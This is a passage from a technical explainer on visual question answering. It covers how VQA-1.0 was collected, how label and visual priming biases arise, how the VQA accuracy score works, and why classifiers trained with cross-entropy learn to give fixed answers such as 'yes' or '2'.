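# Quirks and label biases in visual question answering models, and how the construction of datasets produces them

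## The task, the models and the score

Visual question answering (VQA) is an artificial intelligence task that combines computer vision and language processing. A VQA model receives an image and a question about it in ordinary language, and must return the correct answer, usually a word or two. These models often fail in predictable ways. When asked the colour of a small soda can, a 2016-era model may answer with the most prominent colour in the whole scene, even if the image contains no can. *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?* (Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues, 2018) gives this example as an illustration, not as a measured result.

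In older vision tasks such as object detection, the question is fixed beforehand and only the image changes. Wu, Teney and colleagues (2016) point out in their survey, *Visual Question Answering*, that in VQA the question arrives with the image, so the operations needed to answer it are not known in advance. "How many bikes are there?" requires counting, "What kind of cheese is on the pizza?" requires fine-grained recognition, and "Does this person have 20/20 vision?" requires noticing a pair of glasses and knowing what glasses are for.

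All three questions come from *VQA* (Agrawal, Lu and colleagues, 2015), the paper that introduced the first large dataset for the task, VQA-1.0. The main part of the dataset pairs 204,721 photographs from the public COCO collection with about 614,000 questions. Crowd workers wrote the questions while looking at the photographs, and ten other workers answered each one. The dataset has a multiple-choice version, with 18 options per question, and an open-ended version. Only the open-ended version matters here.

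A quirk is a regular, predictable failure of a model, like the one with the soda can. For example, a model might answer "2" to nearly every counting question. Occasional errors, such as now and then confusing a fox with a dog, are not quirks. Label bias is an uneven distribution of the labels, or correct answers, attached to a dataset's training examples. It can occur across the whole dataset or within one kind of question. Chandrasekaran and colleagues studied a model that is very likely to answer "white" to a "what color" question, and they blame this quirk on label bias in VQA-1.0.

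Researchers sort questions into kinds by their opening words, called the question prefix, such as "How many", "Is there a" or "What color is". The language prior is what the words of a question reveal about the likely answer before anyone has seen the picture. It is written P(A|Q), the probability of answer A given question Q. *Making the V in VQA Matter* (Goyal, Khot and colleagues, 2016) reports that in VQA-1.0 the answer is "yes" for 98% of questions starting with "Is there a clock" and "no" for 69% of "Is the man standing" questions. Evening out the answers across the whole dataset would therefore not be enough to remove the language prior. If the two kinds of question were mixed in the right proportion, "yes" and "no" would be equally common, making P(A) flat, but the opening words would still predict most of the answers.

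A shortcut is a cue that predicts the answer in the training data without being the reason the answer is correct. For example, the word "banana" in a colour question predicts "yellow". A model that relies on this cue will usually be right, but it will be wrong when the photograph shows green bananas.

### From two vectors to one answer

The standard model of 2015 comes from the same paper as the dataset. It treats VQA as classification, picking an answer from a fixed list rather than composing one. It processes the image and the question in separate channels and combines them only at a late stage.

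The image passes through a convolutional neural network (CNN), which detects small local patterns and combines them, layer by layer, into larger ones. Agrawal and colleagues used VGGNet, a CNN already trained to recognise objects in photographs, without changing its weights. They removed its final layer, which assigns the object category, kept the 4,096 numbers that the last hidden layer produces, and rescaled them as a vector to a standard length. The rest of the model receives no other information about the image.

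An LSTM (long short-term memory) network processes the question one word at a time, updating a running state after each word. Each word enters as a vector of 300 numbers. After the last word, the states of the LSTM's two layers, 2,048 numbers in all, represent the whole question.

One more layer in each channel brings both vectors to a length of 1,024 numbers. The model then multiplies them element by element, as when (2, 0, 1) and (3, 5, 0) give (6, 0, 0). An element that is zero in one vector is zero in the product, however large it is in the other. Laying the two vectors end to end instead lowered accuracy by 0.95 percentage points.

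The product goes into a small classifier, which computes one raw number z for each candidate answer. A function called softmax turns these numbers into probabilities that add up to 1:

p(k) = exp(z(k)) / Σ exp(z(j)), where the sum runs over all candidates j.

The model returns the candidate answer with the highest probability. Training adjusts the LSTM and the layers after it to raise the probability of the annotators' answer, but does not change VGGNet.

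The candidates are the 1,000 most frequent answers in the training data. According to Agrawal and colleagues, they cover 82.67% of all the answers in the training and validation portions. *Hierarchical Question-Image Co-Attention for Visual Question Answering* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2016) also uses the top 1,000 but puts the coverage at 86.54%, perhaps because the two teams counted differently. Going from 1,000 to 2,000 candidates raised accuracy by only 0.40 points, and cutting the list to 500 lowered it by 0.82, because rare answers are also rare in the test questions.

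The fixed list has a second consequence, which bears more directly on quirks. Because a softmax always gives some answer the highest probability, the model answers every question, even an absurd one. Chandrasekaran, Yadav and colleagues (2017) note in *It Takes Two to Tango*, an earlier and longer version of their study, that their model had trained only on questions relevant to the image. Given a question about the colour of a woman's shirt and a picture without a woman, the model has no way to reject the question. It has to return one of its 1,000 answers, and since the image contains nothing relevant, the obvious remaining basis for the choice is the wording of the question.

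This design was the norm, though some early systems generated answers word by word. Of the 29 entries in the table of methods that Wu and colleagues compiled in 2016, 21 classify over a predefined set of answers.

### Attention, and three models that recur

A single vector is a coarse summary of a whole photograph. Agrawal and colleagues added the image vector to a simpler model that represents the question by its frequent words. Accuracy rose from 37.96% to 81.12% on "what sport" questions but fell from 43.78% to 40.33% on "how many" questions. A scene-level summary is enough to distinguish a tennis court from a ski slope, but it apparently carries little information about how many zebras there are, and probably little about a soda can on a table.

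An attention model represents the image as a grid of vectors v(n), one for each region, instead of a single vector. It uses the question to compute a weight a(n) for each region, with the weights adding up to 1. The classifier receives the weighted sum Σ a(n)v(n), so a small region can count for more than the entire background if its weight is high.

Much of the evidence on quirks concerns the three models compared in *Analyzing the Behavior of Visual Question Answering Models* (Agrawal, Batra and Parikh, 2016). One of them, CNN+LSTM, is the two-channel model just described, without attention.

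Hierarchical co-attention, by Lu and colleagues, weights the words of the question as well as the regions of the image. They argue that a question about the number of horses in a picture can end in several ways without changing its meaning, and that its first three words, "how many horses", carry nearly all of that meaning. Later studies criticized models for relying on the first few words of a question. In the alternating variant, the model condenses the question into one vector, uses that vector to weight the image regions, and then uses the weighted image to weight the words of the question. It does this for single words, short phrases and the whole question, and combines the results before it classifies. The soda-can illustration also concerns this model, which shows that attention alone does not guarantee that the answer depends on the right object.

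Multimodal compact bilinear pooling (MCB) won the real-image track of the 2016 VQA Challenge, a public contest on the dataset. In *Multimodal Compact Bilinear Pooling for Visual Question Answering and Visual Grounding*, Fukui, Park and colleagues (2016) suspected that element-by-element multiplication is too weak a way to combine image and question, because it multiplies each number only by its counterpart in the same position. The outer product multiplies every number in one vector by every number in the other, but with two vectors of 2,048 numbers and 3,000 candidate answers, a classifier would need 12.5 billion weights. MCB therefore approximates the outer product with a random projection down to 16,000 numbers. Without attention, this raised accuracy from 58.57% to 59.83%. With attention over image regions, MCB reached 62.50%.

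| Model | Form of the image input | How image and question combine | Candidate answers | Accuracy on the validation set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN+LSTM | One vector for the whole image | Element-by-element product | 1,000 | 54.13% |
| Hierarchical co-attention | Weighted regions | Sums at three levels of the question, then further layers | 1,000 | 57.02% |
| MCB | Weighted regions | Compressed outer product | 3,000 | 60.36% |

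The accuracies in the table come from Agrawal and colleagues' 2016 analysis and are for models trained only on the training set. The papers that introduced the models report higher accuracies on the official test set: 58.16% for CNN+LSTM, 62.1% for hierarchical co-attention and 66.5% for MCB. Those models were also trained on the validation questions, and the MCB figure is for an ensemble of seven networks, so the two sets of accuracies are not directly comparable.

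Vision-language models, which learn from large amounts of text and images and answer in free text rather than choosing from 1,000 fixed answers, have replaced all three models. The older models matter here because researchers measured their quirks unusually closely and could trace them to the data. Anyone can count how often "white" is the correct answer in VQA-1.0, for example, but tracing a quirk to the data is much harder when a model was trained on a large part of the web.

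### How the score works

People who look at the same picture do not always give the same answer, and more than one answer may be right. Agrawal and colleagues therefore score a model's answer by the number n of the ten annotators who gave it:

accuracy = min(n/3, 1).

Suppose seven annotators call a sofa "white" and three call it "tan". Both answers have at least three votes, so both score 1. An answer with two votes would score 2/3, and an answer with one vote would score 1/3. An answer that no annotator gave would score 0, even if it is sensible.

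To keep machine scores comparable with human ones, the official evaluation code leaves out each of the ten annotators in turn, applies the formula to the remaining nine, and averages the ten results. The score for "white" stays the same. For "tan", three of the ten rounds leave only two votes, so the average is 0.9. A full score therefore takes four votes rather than three, though most papers quote only the simple formula.

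Before comparing answers, the code makes them lowercase, removes articles and turns number words into digits, as VQA's *Results Format Overview* describes. The answers must then match exactly, so "happy" scores zero if the annotators wrote "joyful". The designers considered measures based on word similarity but rejected them because they tend to rate "left" and "right" as similar. Exact matching is less harsh here than it would be for longer answers, because 89.32% of the answers on real images are single words.

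Human annotators score 83.30% by this measure. Much of the shortfall comes from disagreement among them, as they score 95.77% on yes/no questions but 72.67% on questions that ask for neither a yes or no nor a number. A program that always answers "yes" scores 29.66%, so the useful range of the scale is closer to 30–83% than to 0–100%. Scores also differ widely between kinds of question. CNN+LSTM scores 57.75% overall on the development part of the test set, but 80.50% on yes/no questions, 36.77% on number questions and 43.08% on the rest.

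The score's main limitation for studying quirks is that it measures only the answer. If the van in the picture is white, a model that answers "white" gets full marks whether its output was determined by the van's region of the image or by the words "What color". The overall scores also did little to distinguish models. Agrawal and colleagues observed that by mid-2016 most methods scored between 60% and 70%, and that five points separated the top nine entries in that year's challenge. They instead changed the inputs, cutting questions short and pairing one question with many images, to see when the answer changed.

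## How VQA-1.0 was collected and why its answers are uneven

A model learns to answer "2" to counting questions only if "2" is often the correct answer in its training data. In VQA-1.0 it is, and many other answers are just as unevenly distributed. *A Comprehensive Survey on Visual Question Answering Datasets and Algorithms* (2024) describes the dataset in a table as "Severely biased". Agrawal and colleagues had tried to prevent this by telling the people writing questions that nobody should be able to answer them without looking at the image, and by warning that they would reject work that broke the rule. Even so, each step of the collection added to the label bias.

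### The photographs

The makers of COCO looked for pictures with several objects in a rich setting, and Agrawal and colleagues chose the collection because they expected busy scenes to prompt varied questions. But many COCO photographs resemble one another. Zitnick, Agrawal and colleagues (2016) illustrate this in *Measuring Machine Intelligence Through Visual Question Answering* with a program that captions a new photograph by finding similar-looking ones in the COCO training set and borrowing the most typical of their captions. Human judges rated 21.6% of the borrowed captions as good as or better than captions people had written for the same photograph. More advanced captioning systems of the time reached 27.3%. Zhang, Goyal and colleagues (2015) note in *Yin and Yang* that a caption about a giraffe standing in grass next to a tree fits most of the giraffe photographs in COCO.

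The answers are concentrated in the same way. In Agrawal and colleagues' list of the most frequent answers about photographs, "tennis" occurs 10,941 times, "baseball" 10,299 times and "frisbee" 7,671 times, but "soccer" only 2,504 times. "Bathroom" (8,473) is much more common than "bedroom" (1,500), and "giraffe" (4,027) is more common than "horse" (3,159) or "cow" (2,084). These counts also depend on what people chose to ask, but people probably would not have asked about frisbees three times as often as soccer unless the photographs showed more frisbees.

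A different source of photographs would not have entirely solved the problem. Zitnick and colleagues note that even a random sample of web images has a photographer bias, because people tend to take similar pictures.

### The prompt

The designers ran pilot studies that asked for questions that would defeat a "toddler", an "alien" or a "smart robot". The questions for the toddler were a bit too easy, and those for the robot were the most varied. In the full collection, workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, saw a photograph and read about a robot that could name and locate every object in it. The robot could also recognise the kind of scene, people's expressions and poses, and properties such as colour. The workers had to "stump this smart robot" with a question that any human looking at the image could easily answer.

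Kovashka, Russakovsky and colleagues (2016), in *Crowdsourcing in Computer Vision*, think this wording probably made the work more interesting and so improved the questions. They also point out that workers who want to earn as much as possible per minute may write trivial questions.

Many workers seem to have ignored the list of things the robot already knew. It could supposedly recognise colours and name every object, yet 8.98% of the questions about photographs start with "what color" and 3.60% with "is there". Another 10.28% start with "how many", while only 2.90% start with "where" and 1.20% with "why".

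This uneven mix of questions also affects the overall score. Kafle and Kanan (2017) point out in *An Analysis of Visual Question Answering Algorithms* that a 15% improvement on "Is" and "Are" questions would raise overall accuracy by more than 5%, while answering every "Why" and "Where" question correctly would raise it by only 4.1%.

The rule that a question must require the image did not prevent predictable answers. "Is there a clock tower in the picture?" satisfies the rule, since nobody can be sure of the answer without looking. Nearly all such questions have the answer "yes", but a worker looking at one photograph could not notice this, because the pattern appears only across many questions.

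Three different workers wrote questions for each photograph. The second and third saw the earlier questions and were told the robot already knew those answers, so they had to ask about something else. This made the questions about a single photograph more varied. Repetition across photographs was controlled much less. The instructions told each worker not to reuse a question, but nothing stopped many workers from each asking "What sport is this?" about a different tennis match.

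With so few questions per image, the same question also rarely appeared with two different answers. Zhang and colleagues measured this on the smaller part of VQA-1.0, which has 50,000 clip-art scenes instead of photographs. They found that 92.65% of the yes/no questions in their test set had no matching scene where the same question had the opposite answer.

### Visual priming bias

The most important source of skew is that workers were looking at the image when they thought of a question. Goyal and colleagues, who credit the observation to Zhang and colleagues, call this visual priming bias. In their example, people ask whether a picture contains a clock tower only when it does.

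This is a selection effect, and Bayes' rule shows how strong it can be. The odds of "yes" among the questions that workers actually asked are

P(yes | asked) / P(no | asked) = [P(yes) / P(no)] × [P(asked | yes) / P(asked | no)].

The first ratio on the right depends on how common clock towers are in the photographs. The second is how much more likely a worker is to ask about a clock tower when one is visible. As an invented example, suppose one photograph in 100 shows a clock tower, and a worker is 1,000 times as likely to ask about it when it is there. The odds that the correct answer is "yes" are then 1/99 × 1,000, or about 10 to 1. "Yes" is correct for 91% of these questions, even though 99% of the photographs contain no clock tower.

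This kind of selection would explain why the answer to 98% of "Is there a clock" questions is "yes". Kafle and Kanan report that the answer is "yes" for 79% of all questions that start with "Is there a", and they give the same explanation, that annotators rarely ask whether there is an elephant in the image unless there is one.

Visual priming also affects questions that do not ask for a yes or no. In their 2016 analysis of model behaviour, Agrawal and colleagues found that workers asked "What covers the ground?" only when the ground was covered with snow, although grass or pavement covers the ground in many photographs. A model can therefore always answer this question correctly by saying "snow", even if it cannot recognise snow.

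The same effect probably applies to counting questions. Among the answers about photographs, "2" occurs 80,031 times and "1" occurs 46,537 times, but "0" occurs only 8,812 times. People rarely ask how many of something a photograph shows when it shows none. The wording may also help explain why "2" is more common than "1", since "How many dogs are there?" is an odd question to ask about a picture of one dog.

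The bias can also favour "no". Zhang and colleagues found 22 questions in their clip-art test set that begin with "are there leaves on", and answering "no" to all of them scores 98.18%. Trees with leaves are much more common in the scenes, but people asked about leaves when the tree was bare. People may also be more likely to ask "Is the man standing" when he is sitting or crouching, which could explain why the answer to 69% of those questions is "no", though Goyal and colleagues do not give a reason.

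### Ten short answers

Ten workers answered each question. They were told to give a brief phrase, use digits for numbers, and write "yes" rather than "You bet it is!". They were also told to answer as most other people would. If they had to speculate, they were to choose an answer that most people would agree on, and if they did not know something, such as a dog's breed, they were to give their best guess.

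These instructions make sense for a dataset that scores answers by exact match, because they reduce the number of ways to say the same thing. But they also favour common words. A worker who hesitates between "off-white" and "white" has good reason to type "white". In the list of frequent answers, "white" occurs 41,753 times, "tan" 2,402 times and "beige" 1,170 times. Some of that difference must come from the colours of the objects, and we cannot tell from the counts how much comes from the instructions.

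Because workers were asked for their best guess, they rarely answered that they didn't know. "Unknown", "don't know" and "not sure" together make up only about 0.14% of the roughly 2.5 million answers behind the list. When workers could not tell the answer from the image, most evidently guessed, and their guesses became labels like any other answer.

Agrawal and colleagues counted 23,234 different one-word answers to questions about the photographs. Ten of them ("yes", "no", "2", "1", "white", "3", "red", "blue", "4" and "green") account for 51% of all the answers given.

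### What each percentage is a share of

The published figures on label bias are easy to confuse because some are shares of all questions, some are shares of answers of one type, and others are shares of questions that start with certain words.

| Answer | Share | Of what | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| "yes" or "no" (sometimes "maybe") | 38.37% | All questions about photographs | Agrawal and colleagues |
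| "yes" | 58.83% | Answers to yes/no questions | Agrawal and colleagues |
| "yes" | 79% | Questions starting with "Is there a" | Kafle and Kanan |
| "yes" | 98% | Questions starting with "Is there a clock" | Goyal and colleagues |
| "no" | 69% | Questions starting with "Is the man standing" | Goyal and colleagues |
| "2" | 26.04% | Answers to number questions | Agrawal and colleagues |
| "2" | 39% | Questions starting with "How many" | Goyal and colleagues |
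| "tennis" | 41% | Questions starting with "What sport is" | Goyal and colleagues |
| "white" | 23% | Questions starting with "What color are the" | Zhang and colleagues |

Counting answers over the whole dataset can hide most of the skew. "Tennis" makes up 0.44% of all answers about photographs, but it is correct for 41% of the questions that start with "What sport is". "White" makes up 1.68% of all answers and is correct for 23% of the questions that start with "What color are the". The share for "yes" rises from 58.83% to 79% and then to 98% as the question's opening words become more specific.

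The two figures for "2" can both be right because they measure different things. The 26.04% is the share of all individual annotator answers to number questions. Those questions make up 12.31% of the dataset, while questions starting with "how many" make up 10.28%, so some number questions must start differently. The answer to a question about the number on a player's shirt, for example, is not especially likely to be "2". The 39% is the share of "How many" questions whose correct answer is "2", so an annotator's stray miscount matters less. Neither paper explains the gap, but these two differences probably account for much of it.

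Goyal and colleagues report that answering "yes" to every question that starts with "Do you see a", without reading the rest or looking at the image, gives a VQA accuracy of 87%. This figure is an accuracy, not the share of annotators' answers that were "yes". Under the simple formula, an answer gets full marks if at least three of the ten annotators gave it, so "yes" can get full marks on a question where most of them said "no".

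Suppose ten annotators answer each of four yes/no questions, and "yes" gets ten, four, two and zero votes, while "no" gets the rest. "Yes" then makes up 16 of the 40 answers, or 40%. A program that always answers "yes" scores 1, 1, 2/3 and 0, averaging 67%. A program that always answers "no" scores 0, 1, 1 and 1, averaging 75%, although only 60% of the answers are "no". Each program scores higher than its answer's share of the votes because both get credit when the annotators disagree.

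The gap is large in the real data. "Yes" makes up 58.83% of the answers to yes/no questions about photographs, but a program that always answers "yes" scores 70.81% on such questions in the development part of the test set. For the clip-art scenes, the share is 55.86% and the score is 68.67%. Zhang and colleagues built a clip-art test set with largely balanced "yes" and "no" answers, but a program that always answered "no" still scored 63.85% on it. A score in the sixties on yes/no questions is therefore not evidence that a model has learned anything.

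### Regularities of the world and artefacts of collection

Some of this skew reflects the world rather than a fault in the dataset. Most bananas are yellow, so any unbiased collection of questions about bananas will have many "yellow" answers. The skew in the clock tower questions, however, comes only from how people chose what to ask.

One way to separate regularities of the world from artefacts of collection is to imagine asking a question about every photograph for which it makes sense. The usual answer to "What color is the banana?" would still be "yellow", so that skew reflects the world. But the answer to "Is there a clock tower?" would change from nearly always "yes" to nearly always "no", because its skew is an artefact of how the questions were collected.

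Goyal and colleagues nearly ran this test when they asked workers to find, for each question, a similar photograph with a different answer. For example, workers typically could not find one for "What colour is the banana?" where the answer was something other than "yellow". Goyal and colleagues also suspect that COCO may contain no photograph for which the answer to "Is the woman flying?" is "yes".

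The distinction matters when a model is used outside the dataset. A model that answers "yellow" without checking the image will be right about most bananas anywhere, but a model that answers "yes" to "Is there a clock" has learned a pattern specific to how the questions were collected. Mechanical Turk workers could see the photograph, and they tended to ask about clocks that were in it. Agrawal and colleagues mention helping visually impaired people as a use for VQA. Someone who cannot see a picture may ask whether there is a clock in it because they do not know, and a model that answers "yes" by default will mislead them whenever there is none.

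Some skews come from the source of the images much more than from the world or the people asking the questions. The clearest cases are in the clip-art scenes, where "no" is always the correct answer to "Is it raining?" and "Is the door open?" because, as Zhang and colleagues explain, the clip-art library contains no rain and no open doors. The 41% for "tennis" is probably a milder example, since nothing suggests that tennis accounts for two fifths of all sport.

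Other skews have more than one cause. "2" may be a common answer partly because eyes, shoes and people in couples come in twos, and partly because the prompt asked for questions that a person could answer easily, which favours things quick to count. The published answer shares do not separate these causes.

### Answering without the image

Agrawal and colleagues collected one set of data that bears on how much of the skew comes from common knowledge. For each question, they asked three people to answer without seeing the image. If most of the skew came from common knowledge, these people should have done well, and their answers should have been distributed much like those of people who saw the image.

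People who answered the questions without seeing the image scored 40.81% overall, compared with 83.30% for people who saw it. Those without the image scored 67.60% on yes/no questions, 25.77% on number questions and 21.22% on the rest. Zitnick and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, report lower scores for what appears to be the same comparison, 33% without the image and 78% with it, and do not explain the difference. Either way, common knowledge was enough for some questions but not for most.

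Agrawal and colleagues also describe the distributions of colours, numbers and even yes/no answers as surprisingly different between people who saw the image and people who did not. According to Zitnick and colleagues, people who could not see the image tended to answer "red" to "What color" questions, whereas "white" is the most common colour among those who could. So the frequency of "white" does not seem to come from people's prior expectations. It more likely reflects the objects in COCO photographs and the ones that workers chose to ask about.

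People who answered without seeing the image also strongly favoured "yes" on yes/no questions. They may have treated the question itself as evidence. If someone asks whether there is a dog in a picture, it is reasonable to suspect that there is.

The 40.81% probably understates how well people could guess without the image, though, because the participants were told to give a "plausible" answer rather than the one most likely to be correct. A plausible answer was one that someone else who also could not see the scene would think could be right. "Red" is a plausible colour for a ball, even if more of the balls in the dataset are white.

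Even so, a program that always says "yes" scores slightly higher on yes/no questions than these people did, and a question-only model reaches about 50% overall. The model had an advantage over the people because it had seen hundreds of thousands of questions from the same dataset with their answers. It could learn that bananas are yellow and that workers do not ask about clocks that aren't in the image.

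### Gender and race

The same steps can produce social biases. In *Gender and Racial Bias in Visual Question Answering Datasets*, Hirota, Nakashima and Garcia (2022) studied VQA v2.0 and four other datasets. They did not study VQA-1.0, but VQA v2.0 builds on its photographs and questions. They counted 64,990 questions about men and 31,690 about women, and suggest that the imbalance may start with COCO, which has more than twice as many images of men. "Skateboarding" was an answer 835 times for men and 60 times for women, a much larger gap than the difference in question counts explains. In answers to questions about race, "White" or "Caucasian" appeared about 3.45 times as often as "Black" or "African".

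Many of the stereotyped answers that Hirota and colleagues found by hand were to questions that could not be answered from the image. When asked what two women were talking about, for example, annotators answered "men", "hair" and "shopping". The researchers found no such examples in two of the other datasets, Visual7W and GQA. Visual7W's makers filtered out unanswerable questions, and GQA's makers generated questions automatically from descriptions of the images.

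## How training turns uneven answers into a habit

CNN+LSTM learns from VQA-1.0 by minimising the cross-entropy loss, the standard training objective for classifiers. For a single example, this loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct answer. Cadene, Dancette and colleagues (2019), in *RUBi*, a paper on making VQA models rely less on the question, define it over n examples in a form equivalent to

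L = −(1/n) Σ log p(a | v, q),

where each example has an image v, a question q and a correct answer a. A model can lower this loss a long way by learning the language prior. For some questions, the image then offers almost no further improvement.

### What the image can add

With logarithms to base 2, the loss is measured in bits. If the model assigns the correct answer a probability of 1/2, the loss is 1 bit. At a probability of 1/4 the loss is 2 bits, and at a probability of 1 it is zero.

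Take the questions starting with "Is there a clock", where the answer is "yes" 98% of the time. Suppose a model ignores the image and always gives "yes" the probability r and "no" the probability 1 − r. Its average loss is

−0.98 log₂ r − 0.02 log₂(1 − r).

The average loss is 1 bit at r = 0.5, 0.22 bits at r = 0.9 and 0.14 bits at r = 0.98. At r = 0.999 it rises to 0.20 bits, because the few questions with the answer "no" then incur a very large loss. The loss is lowest at exactly r = 0.98. With any number of possible answers, the best predictor that ignores the image likewise outputs the answer shares, P(A|Q). Its average loss is the conditional entropy H(A|Q), which measures how uncertain the answer remains for someone who knows only the question.

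A model that also uses the image V can at best output P(A|Q,V), at an average loss of H(A|Q,V). The image can therefore lower the loss by at most

H(A|Q) − H(A|Q,V).

Entropy is never negative here, so this gain cannot exceed H(A|Q). The limit is about 0.14 bits for the clock questions and 1 bit for a yes/no question with evenly divided answers. The incentive to use the image becomes small only when the answers are extremely skewed. "Is the man standing" questions, 69% of which are answered "no", still allow a gain of up to 0.89 bits.

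In practice the gain is smaller than H(A|Q) because annotators disagree. Even a perfect view of a sofa does not reveal whether a given annotator typed "white" or "tan".

The question also accounts for most of the early progress in training. A new model gives its 1,000 candidate answers roughly equal probabilities, so its loss is about 10 bits per question. Learning how often each answer occurs for the clock questions cuts the loss on them to 0.14 bits, a reduction of more than 98%. Even when a yes/no question's answers are evenly split, learning that the answer is either "yes" or "no" removes nine of the ten bits.

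Training changes the model's weights according to the gradients of the loss. For each example, cross-entropy loss pushes the raw number for the correct answer up by 1 − p, where p is that answer's current probability, and pushes the number for every other answer down by that answer's own probability. Suppose "yes" is correct for 98 of 100 clock questions, and the model has learned to give it a probability of 98%. The 98 "yes" examples each push the number for "yes" up by 0.02, or 1.96 in total, and the two "no" examples each push it down by 0.98, also 1.96 in total. The pushes cancel, so the model can't lower the loss any further using only the wording of the question.

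Only an image feature that separates the 98 pictures from the other two can still help, and the pushes for learning it total 3.92. If the answers were evenly divided, each of the 100 questions would contribute 0.5, for a total of 50, a training signal about 13 times as strong. Cadene and colleagues give a similar explanation for why strongly biased models always answer "yellow" when asked the colour of a banana. The dataset has too few bananas of other colours for the model to learn to use the image.

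This calculation treats each kind of question separately, but a real model uses the same weights for all of them. It could learn to recognise colours from questions about shirts and then apply that to bananas. The loss doesn't rule this out, so experiments are needed to find out whether it happens.

### From a skew to a fixed answer

A model that has learned P(A|Q) perfectly assigns a probability to each candidate answer, and its answer becomes fixed only in the last step, when it returns the most probable one. According to Goyal and colleagues, "2" is the correct answer to 39% of "How many" questions. A model that has learned the answer shares for these questions but cannot count will give "2" a probability of 0.39 and every other answer less. It will therefore answer "2" every time, although "2" is correct for only 39% of the questions.

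A model maximizes its accuracy by picking the most probable answer. A model that always answers "no" to "Is the man standing" questions is right 69% of the time. If it instead answered at random in the proportions found in the data, it would be right only 57% of the time (0.69² + 0.31²).

Of course, most models extract something from the image. Bayes' rule shows how strong that evidence has to be to change the answer:

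P(no | Q,V) / P(yes | Q,V) = [P(no | Q) / P(yes | Q)] × [P(V | no,Q) / P(V | yes,Q)].

For the clock questions, the first ratio on the right is 2/98, or 1/49. So the model will answer "no" only if the second ratio is more than 49, meaning that what it extracts from the image must be over 49 times as likely when there is no clock as when there is one.

As an invented example, suppose "yes" is the right answer to 98% of the questions that ask whether there is a clock, and part of the model detects clocks with 95% accuracy, whether or not there is one. When it finds no clock, the evidence favours "no" by 0.95/0.05, or 19 to 1, but "yes" still has a probability of 72%. If the answers were evenly divided, the same evidence would give "no" a probability of 95%. With 98% "yes" answers, the detector would have to be right more than 98% of the time to change the model's answer to "no".

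Overruling the detector scores higher on this dataset, because always answering "yes" is right 98% of the time and following the detector would be right 95% of the time. But in a collection where one photograph in 100 contains a clock, always answering "yes" would be right only 1% of the time, while the detector would still be right 95% of the time.

CNN+LSTM's accuracy on individual answers fits this account but does not prove it. Agrawal and colleagues found that the model does well when the correct answer is "wii", "tennis" or "bathroom", less well when it is "1", "2" or "3", and particularly badly when it is "5", "6", "7", "8" or "10". High counts are rare answers, so the model needs strong evidence from the image to overcome its prior against them. They are also harder to read from an image, and we cannot tell from these accuracies how much each cause contributes.

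### How far the question alone goes

The same paper measured how well several simpler methods perform when given only part of the input. All the machine scores below are for open-ended questions about photographs in the development part of the test set.

| Method | What it uses | All | Yes/no | Number | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image-only model | Image | 28.13% | 64.01% | 0.42% | 3.77% |
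| Always "yes" | Nothing | 29.66% | 70.81% | 0.39% | 1.15% |
| Commonest answer per question type | First words of the question | 37.54% | 71.03% | 35.77% | 9.38% |
| People without the image | Question | 40.81% | 67.60% | 25.77% | 21.22% |
| Nearest neighbour | Question and image | 42.70% | 71.89% | 24.36% | 21.94% |
| Best question-only model | Question | 50.39% | 78.41% | 34.68% | 30.03% |
| CNN+LSTM | Question and image | 57.75% | 80.50% | 36.77% | 43.08% |

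The nearest-neighbour method finds the four training questions most similar to the new question, picks the one whose image is most similar to the new image, and copies that question's most common answer. The best question-only model is the LSTM half of CNN+LSTM with its own classifier.

The image-only model scores lower than a program that uses no input. An image alone doesn't show whether the question calls for a colour, a number or a "yes". "Yes" is the most common answer overall, so any other answer is usually less likely to be correct.

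Adding the image raises the best question-only score by 7.36 points. People who see the image score 83.30%, so the image closes a bit more than a fifth of the gap between the question-only model and people. In a test by Agrawal and colleagues, people given the question and a written caption instead of the image scored 57.47% on a sample of 3,000 training questions, almost the same as CNN+LSTM with the image.

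Most of the model's gain comes from questions whose answers are neither yes/no nor numbers, where the image adds 13 points. The image adds almost nothing on number questions. A question-only model that represents the question by its frequent words, with extra markers for the first three, scores 36.70% on them, and the full model scores 36.77%. Giving the most common answer for each question type scores 35.77% without a neural network.

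The entropy limit explains only some of this. It fits questions starting with "is there", which leave little to gain. Adding the image to the simpler model changed its accuracy on them from 86.50% to 86.37%. But the limit does not explain the counting questions. If "2" is the most common answer and is correct only 39% of the time, then the words "How many" leave at least 1.5 bits of uncertainty. "Tennis" makes up a similar share of the answers to "What sport is" questions, 41%, and adding the image more than doubled the accuracy on those.

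The difference probably arises because the classifier receives the vector F that VGGNet produces, not the photograph V. F can reduce uncertainty about the answer by at most H(A|Q) − H(A|Q,F). Since F seems to carry little information about the number of objects, H(A|Q,F) is nearly as large as H(A|Q) for counting questions, and the model relies on the prior even though the photograph contains the answer.

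In an appendix to their 2016 analysis of model behaviour, Agrawal and colleagues replaced either the image or the question with an average vector, then restored it and counted how many answers changed. Restoring the question changed about 40% more answers than restoring the image, for both CNN+LSTM and hierarchical co-attention.

People who answered without seeing the image scored almost ten points lower than the best question-only model, but the comparison is imperfect and does not show that the model has better common sense. The people did not know the dataset's answer conventions, which matter under exact matching, while the model chooses from a list of answers that annotators used. The people were also scored on a different part of the test set, though this should matter little, since CNN+LSTM's scores on the two parts differ by only 0.41 points.

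However, wording conventions cannot explain the model's 11-point lead on yes/no questions. That lead probably had more to do with the model being trained on the dataset's own questions and people being told to give an answer that was merely plausible.

Jabri, Joulin and van der Maaten (2016), in *Revisiting Visual Question Answering Baselines*, ran a similar comparison on Visual7W, a dataset of questions with four possible answers each. Their model takes a candidate answer as input and predicts whether it is correct. It scored 67.1% with the image, question and answer, 58.5% without the image, and 52.9% with the answer alone, which is more than twice the 25% expected from guessing. On questions about colours and shapes, the full model scored about 57%, and the version without the image scored 52%.

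They also trained the model on VQA-1.0's multiple-choice questions and tested it on Visual7W. The version without the image scored 41.1% instead of 58.5%, even though both datasets use COCO photographs. Much of what it had learned from the text was evidently specific to VQA-1.0. But the image is sometimes more useful than the question. On Visual7W, the model did better with the image and candidate answers (63.8%) than with the question and candidate answers, perhaps because four answers such as "yellow" and "black" already reveal what the question is about.

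### Familiar questions and familiar answers

If a model mostly reproduces the answer frequencies in its training data, it should do worse on questions unlike those it was trained on. Agrawal and colleagues tested this on the validation set with three models (CNN+LSTM, hierarchical co-attention and MCB) and called their behaviour "myopic".

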